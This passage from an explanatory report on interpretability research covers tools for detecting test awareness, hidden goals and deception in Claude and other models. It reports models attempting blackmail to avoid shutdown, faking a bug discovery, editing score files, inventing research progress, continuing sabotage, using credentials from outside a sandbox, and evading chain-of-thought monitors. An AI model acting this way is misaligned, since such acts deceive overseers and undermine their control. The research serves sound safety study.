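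The method's resource needs should grow more slowly than a dictionary's. For a model as wide as Kimi K3, J would contain 7,168 × 7,168 numbers, or about 51 million per layer and 4.8 billion for all 93 layers. A dictionary with a billion features would need about 14 trillion for one layer. The lens needs fewer numbers because it isn't designed to list everything. It has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can miss a concept with no one-word name. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as two separate words that a person has to put together.

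### Planted goals seen through the lens

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model from the auditing game. Just before the model answered ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words in some middle layers. They never appeared in a similar model without the planted objective. The team found neither word when it applied the logit lens to the model with the planted objective.

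This would have been a valuable clue for the team that failed, but the lens researchers already knew which words to count. Most of the other words at the same point were ordinary ones such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". An investigator who didn't know the answer might have missed "reward" among them, and even after noticing it would have needed further experiments to work out what it meant. Comparing the model with an earlier version would help, because the new words would stand out.

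Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. They first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, then on the tasks, and finally gave it safety training. The resulting model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on longer coding tasks. When someone asked it for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began its answer. For a normal model, the lens showed words such as "code" and "request".

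A behavioural test could also have caught this model if it included the right kind of coding task. The lens produced a warning even on requests that gave the model no reason to cheat, which could help investigators who don't know where the problem lies. However, the warning words were already common after the model had read the documents, before it had practised cheating, so they could show that a model has learned a lot about cheating, not that it intends to cheat. Safety training only partly reduced the signal, which fits the misbehaviour that remained, but the number of suspicious words doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

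### Testing a model that recognises tests

If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour may not show what it would do elsewhere, and more behavioural testing can't easily fix this. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, because the model often wrote that a scenario looked artificial. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress the model's representation of being tested, it misbehaved more often. Nanda chose this work as the first example in his talk on pragmatic interpretability.

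Gurnee and colleagues repeated the idea with the lens. Their scenario gives Sonnet 4.5 access to a company's email, where it learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is also having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The team removed the directions for about 30 words connected with tests and fiction, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

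| | Unaltered model | Test-related words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

This is the clearest case in which evidence from inside a model changed the conclusion of a safety test. Sonnet 4.5's behaviour alone suggested that it wouldn't blackmail anyone in this situation, but the experiment showed that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. The result was also somewhat reassuring, because the altered model still refused in 93% of runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong.

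The 7% rate isn't an estimate of what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real company. Removing words such as "experiment" and "scenario" might also disrupt reasoning that has nothing to do with tests. Researchers could check for this by removing the same number of unrelated words and seeing whether blackmail became more common.

A developer could instead try to make the test more realistic. But if the model then stopped mentioning tests, the developer would need a way to tell whether it no longer detected the test or detected it without mentioning it. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score for this from the lens's readings for "fictional" and "simulation". When researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 to look more like ordinary use, the average score fell in all 11, and by a statistically significant amount in eight. In a separate comparison, 12 of 16 evaluations from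 Anthropic's pre-release audits scored higher than real sessions in which Anthropic's staff used Claude for programming.

The score is far from perfect. When the team compared it with the outputs of a model trained to describe activations, the score ranked a moment the model had flagged above one it hadn't about 85% of the time. The model can also be wrong, so agreement between the two methods is encouraging but doesn't prove that either is accurate.

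In the same investigation, one SAE feature responded most strongly to passages of technical prose, including one about the expansion of the universe, so a researcher might have labelled it "scientific writing". The lens associated it with "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature turned out to respond to hoaxes and April Fools' papers, and to the emails in the blackmail scenario. Suppressing it reduced the number of runs in which Claude said it was in a test from 28 to 10 out of 50. This is better evidence for the discovery argument than the missing question marks, because the feature revealed how the model assessed its situation, and a researcher who only read the passages would have misinterpreted it.

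### Audits before release

Anthropic has also used evidence from inside its models to interpret their strange behaviour before release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model, describes one case. An automated auditor told the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude didn't mention these results and instead reported research progress that it had made up.

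Gurnee and colleagues found "fake", "injection" and "fraud" in the J-space while Claude was reading the results it left out, which suggests that it had recognised them as an attempt to manipulate it. That would explain the omission better than a wish to hide bad news about its developer, but it doesn't excuse the progress Claude invented. Someone could also have asked Claude why it left the results out, though its answer might not have been reliable.

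The pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 found more cases. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its plan and "fake" as it decided to add the bug. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing the performance scores. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false numbers.

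Anyone who read these transcripts carefully could have seen what Opus had done. The internal evidence mainly helps determine whether the model made an honest mistake or represented its action as deceptive at the time, and developers would want to correct these problems in different ways. The evidence could also direct a reviewer to the right place in a very long transcript.

However, individual words are easy to misread. In a third case, a calculator gave Opus the wrong answer and the model replaced it with the right one without saying so. The lens showed "hiding", which looks incriminating, but the word appeared before the calculator had returned anything. The team thinks it reflected an instruction that the model's use of tools was private.

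People can't read every position in every transcript, so the team also gave the lens to an AI investigator. It had to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, and a judge scored its answers and evidence out of ten. On four of the transcripts, the investigator scored about as well with the lens as with written descriptions of activations. On the other two, it scored much worse with the lens, at 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9.

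One of those two shows how little anyone can conclude from such scores. A user wrote to Claude in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Claude replied in Russian. The written descriptions suggested that Claude had taken the user for a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared, but the lens showed nothing Russian that early. The judge marked the lens-based answer wrong because the answer key came from a study that used the written descriptions, though no independent evidence established which tool was right.

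Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous model. A harmful habit that a model had often practised might bypass the J-space, just as Claude continued a Spanish passage without using the word "Spanish" in the J-space. The lens's output is also unreadable in roughly the first third of the network and at some later positions.

### Using the J-space to train a model

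The research also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with words it could say, teaching it what to say about a situation might change how it reasons in that situation, even when nobody asks it to say anything.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give answers based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They trained it only on these reflections, not on better ways to complete the tasks. They then ran two tests in which nobody asked for a reflection. A language model graded the answers from 0 for honest to 1 for deceptive:

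| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics-related words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a bug that an AI agent had made up | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Playing a role with secret instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The last column suggests that most of the improvement in the first test, and part of the improvement in the second, depended on the words that training had added to the J-space. The second result is harder to interpret because removing such words also raised the original model's deception score from 0.38 to 0.48.

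Behavioural tests were enough to show that the training worked. The idea for the method came from interpretability research, which also gave some evidence about why it succeeded. Developers who want to use it will need to know whether it works better than ordinary training on examples of honest behaviour.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the method more easily than the claims about Claude. Neuronpedia offers lens readings for open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. Anthropic also invited several experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda's reply includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model.

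The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed drafts with Jack Lindsey over several weeks, and Anthropic added experiments partly in response to their questions. For example, they asked for a test of whether two thoughts compete for space, and the team found that Claude did somewhat worse at arithmetic when it also had to keep another concept in mind. Most company research receives less scrutiny before publication, but Dehaene and Naccache still depended on Anthropic to run the experiments on Claude.

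The results that matter most for safety are the hardest to verify. Replications on open models can show that the lens finds meaningful words, but not that Sonnet 4.5 would have attempted blackmail if it hadn't recognised the test. An outside evaluator without access to the model's activations could have run the same scenario 180 times and seen no blackmail, but could not have repeated the experiment that produced 13 attempts.

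## Whether the tools improve as fast as the models change

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested what happened when it suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. A few years earlier, interpretability studies usually appeared long after the models they described. The table shows the lag between each model's release and a well-known study of it. The last row comes from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines that system card in detail.

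| Model | Released | Study | Lag | What the study explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | Wang and colleagues, November 2022 | 45 months | How the model completes one type of sentence |
| GPT-2 XL | November 2019 | Bills and colleagues, May 2023 | 42 months | About half of the variation in activations, for 1.7% of neurons |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 (announced) | Lieberum and colleagues, July 2023 | 16 months | Part of how the model picks a letter in multiple-choice questions |
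| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | 15 months | Features at one layer, with large errors |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | early March 2024 | Templeton and colleagues, late May 2024 | under 3 months | At least 65% of the variation at one layer |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | early November 2024 | Ameisen and colleagues, late March 2025 | nearly 5 months | Single answers, with satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts |
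| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | Cammarata, October 2026 | 18 months | One main job for roughly 90% of neuron poles, by a loose standard |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Anthropic's pre-release audit | none | Whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026 | 5 months | Words the model might say, at selected moments |
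| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cammarata, October 2026 | 3 months | A preliminary audit of neurons, with details to follow |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Anthropic's pre-release audit | none | Signs that awareness of being tested shaped a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts |

The lag has fallen from nearly four years to a few months, and to zero where Anthropic studies a model before release, but the tools haven't necessarily improved at the same rate. Much larger models than GPT-2 small existed in 2022, but outsiders couldn't download the leading ones, and experiments on a small model cost less. Short lags also aren't new. Barez and colleagues mention in their survey that Zeiler and Fergus showed in 2014 what AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had learned. Research on the language model BERT had its own name, BERTology, within about two years of the model's release.

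Access to the model seems to matter most. Every lag of less than a year in the table, except the one for Kimi K3, comes from Anthropic studying its own models. Cammarata, who works at another company, could study Kimi K3 so soon because anyone can download its parameters.

The last column shows much less progress. Its percentages measure different things, so they can't show a trend, and no study in the table claims to fully explain a large model. The two audits with no lag covered only narrow questions about how a model responds to tests. A short lag means researchers can apply a tool to a new model quickly, but they may need years more to understand the model.

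### Changes other than size

Newer models would be harder to explain even if they had stopped growing. One reason is that they reason at length before answering, while an attribution graph explains a single token. If each graph took a researcher, say, two hours, explaining all 10,000 tokens of a long chain of thought would take about ten years of full-time work. Researchers could explain only the tokens that matter, but they would first have to identify them.

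Randomness makes long reasoning even harder to study. The system usually picks each token partly at random, so a small change to one activation can lead to a different word, which may change the rest of the text. Researchers therefore have to compare many runs. The altered Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 7% of runs. At that rate, there is an 11% chance that the behaviour won't appear in any of 30 runs.

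Each experimental run takes longer when the model uses tools. Suppose a coding agent reads a file at step 3, edits it at step 40 and conceals the edit at step 200. To test whether an activation at step 3 affected the agent's later actions, researchers must restore the computer to its earlier state, patch the activation and let the agent continue. If the patch makes the agent open a different file, every later step will differ, and researchers can no longer usefully compare the two runs token by token. At an hour per run, testing 100 candidate features 30 times each would take 3,000 hours of computer time.

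In mixture-of-experts models, a small change can also have an abrupt effect. Kimi K3 uses only the 16 highest-scoring experts for each token. If the 16th expert scores 0.50 and the 17th scores 0.49, an experiment that raises the second score above 0.50 will swap one expert for the other. Researchers could not predict this swap from a gradient. Each layer has about 7 × 10³³ possible sets of 16 experts. An average expert handles only one token in 56, so researchers need about 56 times as much text to collect as many activations from it as from an ordinary MLP.

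Some developers are changing the transformer architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which send the running sum through the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets a model do more computation before it writes each word. A neuron could have a different function on each pass, so researchers would have to check whether a neuron's label from one pass is accurate for the others.

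Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy Astra's loops and extend them until people couldn't follow any of a model's reasoning steps. They didn't necessarily think the loops had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

### How much carries over to the next model

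Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026, and those for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are dated 9 June and 1 September. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On average, a new version arrived every 72 days. At that rate, if researchers began a five-month study on the day one version came out, two more would appear before they finished.

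The study could still be useful if its results held for later versions. Methods carry over fairly well. Other groups rebuilt circuit tracing for open models, and the Jacobian lens worked on several Claude models. The measure behind the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 also has results for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so Anthropic can evidently repeat the procedure across releases. It is harder to establish whether a given score means the same thing in each model.

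Trained tools carry over to new models less easily, because each is trained on one model's activations. Even a new version of the same size may represent a concept along a different direction. Retraining an activation oracle takes few resources, but a large feature dictionary needs far more data, and someone would then have to explain the new features.

Findings about one model seem to hold broadly for others, but not always in detail. Attention heads that continue repeated text occur in many language models, but Google DeepMind's explanation of why Gemini resisted shutdown didn't fully fit OpenAI's Codex models. Researchers can use an old explanation as a good first guess about a new model, but they still have to test it.

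Comparing separate feature dictionaries is a poor way to measure what has changed. Even dictionaries for the same model can differ greatly, so a mismatch between two versions wouldn't show that the model had changed. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models at once:

shared strengths: f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

older model: x̂₁ = c₁ + D₁f

newer model: x̂₂ = c₂ + D₂f

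Here x₁ and x₂ are the two models' activations on the same text, E₁ and E₂ contain the patterns the crosscoder detects, and b, c₁ and c₂ are constants. Each feature has one strength and two directions, one in D₁ and one in D₂. If a feature's direction has length 1 in the newer model and almost 0 in the older one, the newer model may have learned something new. Researchers could examine such features first and reuse their existing explanations of the rest.

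Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a list of the company's interpretability papers, describes its February 2025 work on comparing models this way as a preliminary note. As in a sparse autoencoder, the penalty can also shrink weak signals to zero, so a concept the older model used weakly may appear to be missing.

A more direct test would take a random sample of explained features from one release, find their counterparts in the next, and check how many explanations still predict the activations. If 95% of explanations survived each release, 86% would survive three, but at 70% per release only 34% would, and researchers would spend most of their time redoing old work. Barez and colleagues also list transfer to designs other than the transformer as an open problem. Changes such as looping make it more pressing.

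### Written reasoning is becoming a poorer record

Reading a model's chain of thought has been the easiest way to find out why it did something, but the chain of thought was never a complete record. In April 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether they mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

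Omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of a model's written reasoning false. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

OpenAI has since reported a decline in monitorability between two of its own models. Monitorability is how much incriminating information a model's reasoning contains when the model misbehaves. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's account of its two sets of tests, one in which OpenAI leaves the model's reasoning alone and one in which it gives the model an incentive to evade the monitor.

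The Stack reports that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so the decrease isn't only a result of shorter outputs giving a monitor less to read.

Controllability, a related measure, is how well a model can change its written reasoning on request, for example by leaving out a certain subject. According to Forkast, it rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. Developers usually want a model to follow instructions, but a model with this ability can also choose to hide parts of its reasoning.

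OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be possible mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. These results show that Astra can hide what it is doing, but not that it often tries to.

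Anthropic has seen similar signs. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview had to continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its actions were much more likely than those of Opus 4.6 to conflict with its written reasoning. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling its reasoning, and called this weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

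Mythos 5.2 writes more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspects a test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also looks for suspicions that the model doesn't write down. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

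cheema objects that the figure doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This matters for one of Anthropic's most encouraging results. The company ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a model away from other systems. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, while Mythos 5 had done so in 39%. The newer model may be much better behaved, or it may have recognised more of the scenarios as tests. Anthropic could investigate this by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, and running the scenarios again.

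OpenAI's models also treat tests differently from ordinary work. In a November study, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57–83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6–23.5% of the real programming sessions OpenAI examined.

### The extra demand on internal methods

Letting a monitor read more of a model's reasoning doesn't always help it catch violations. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. Exame reports that OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. The other model's justifications may have misled the reviewer, and the institute warns that models from one family may miss the same problems. Other researchers have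 found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone didn't.

If other layers of defence weaken, interpretability tools have to improve just to keep a system as safe as it was. For example, a chain-of-thought monitor and a probe that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss 1%, provided their failures are independent. If the monitor starts missing 30%, the probe's miss rate has to fall to about 3.3%, a third of what it was, to keep the total at 1%.

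The decline also weakens the pragmatists' case for relying on chain-of-thought monitoring. If models write down less of their important reasoning, researchers will have to answer more questions from activations, where their tools make more mistakes. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

### Amodei's target for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Anthropic's documents suggest that the company was still some way from that goal in the second half of 2026.

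Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a severe and pervasive undiscovered problem is very unlikely in the models it covers. The argument relies on direct assessment, but also on experience with earlier models and knowledge of how Anthropic trained the new ones. The report also lists reasons for doubt. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, some problems that appear only in certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects, and a model's abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

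The following month, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It said it was less certain after recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic would have had less need to revise its estimate if its internal tools had reliably found most problems. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability alongside monitoring during training, transcript reviews and outside testing.

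The company has made progress towards the target. In 2025, it could suppress one model's awareness of tests, and by late 2026 it was scoring internal evidence across whole sets of audit transcripts. Its interpretability team has also shifted from trying to explain everything towards detecting unspoken intentions, which fits the target better.

But nobody can say what share of problems the tools detect, because nobody has a complete list of the problems. A team that found 80 out of 100 planted problems still wouldn't know how many natural ones it had missed. Anthropic could make the target testable by stating in advance which kinds of problem count, what detection rate it requires and how many false alarms it will accept.

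### The size of the field

Whether interpretability can catch up also depends on how many people work on it. The review of AI safety research that put *Reverse engineering* at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people lists another 30 to 60 separately under *Other interpretability*, which would bring the total to 130 to 260.

These are rough guesses. The reviewers don't explain how they reached either figure, and the upper end of each range is twice the lower end. The two groups also overlap, since the researcher Lee Sharkey appears in both. The total leaves out work that the review classifies elsewhere. Each figure describes a single point in time, so the estimates can't show whether the field is growing as fast as the number of models it has to study.

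AI assistance could make interpretability researchers more productive, but it also helps the people who build models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If interpretability research sped up by the same factor, the present gap would remain. The gap would close only if AI helped more with explaining models than with building them.
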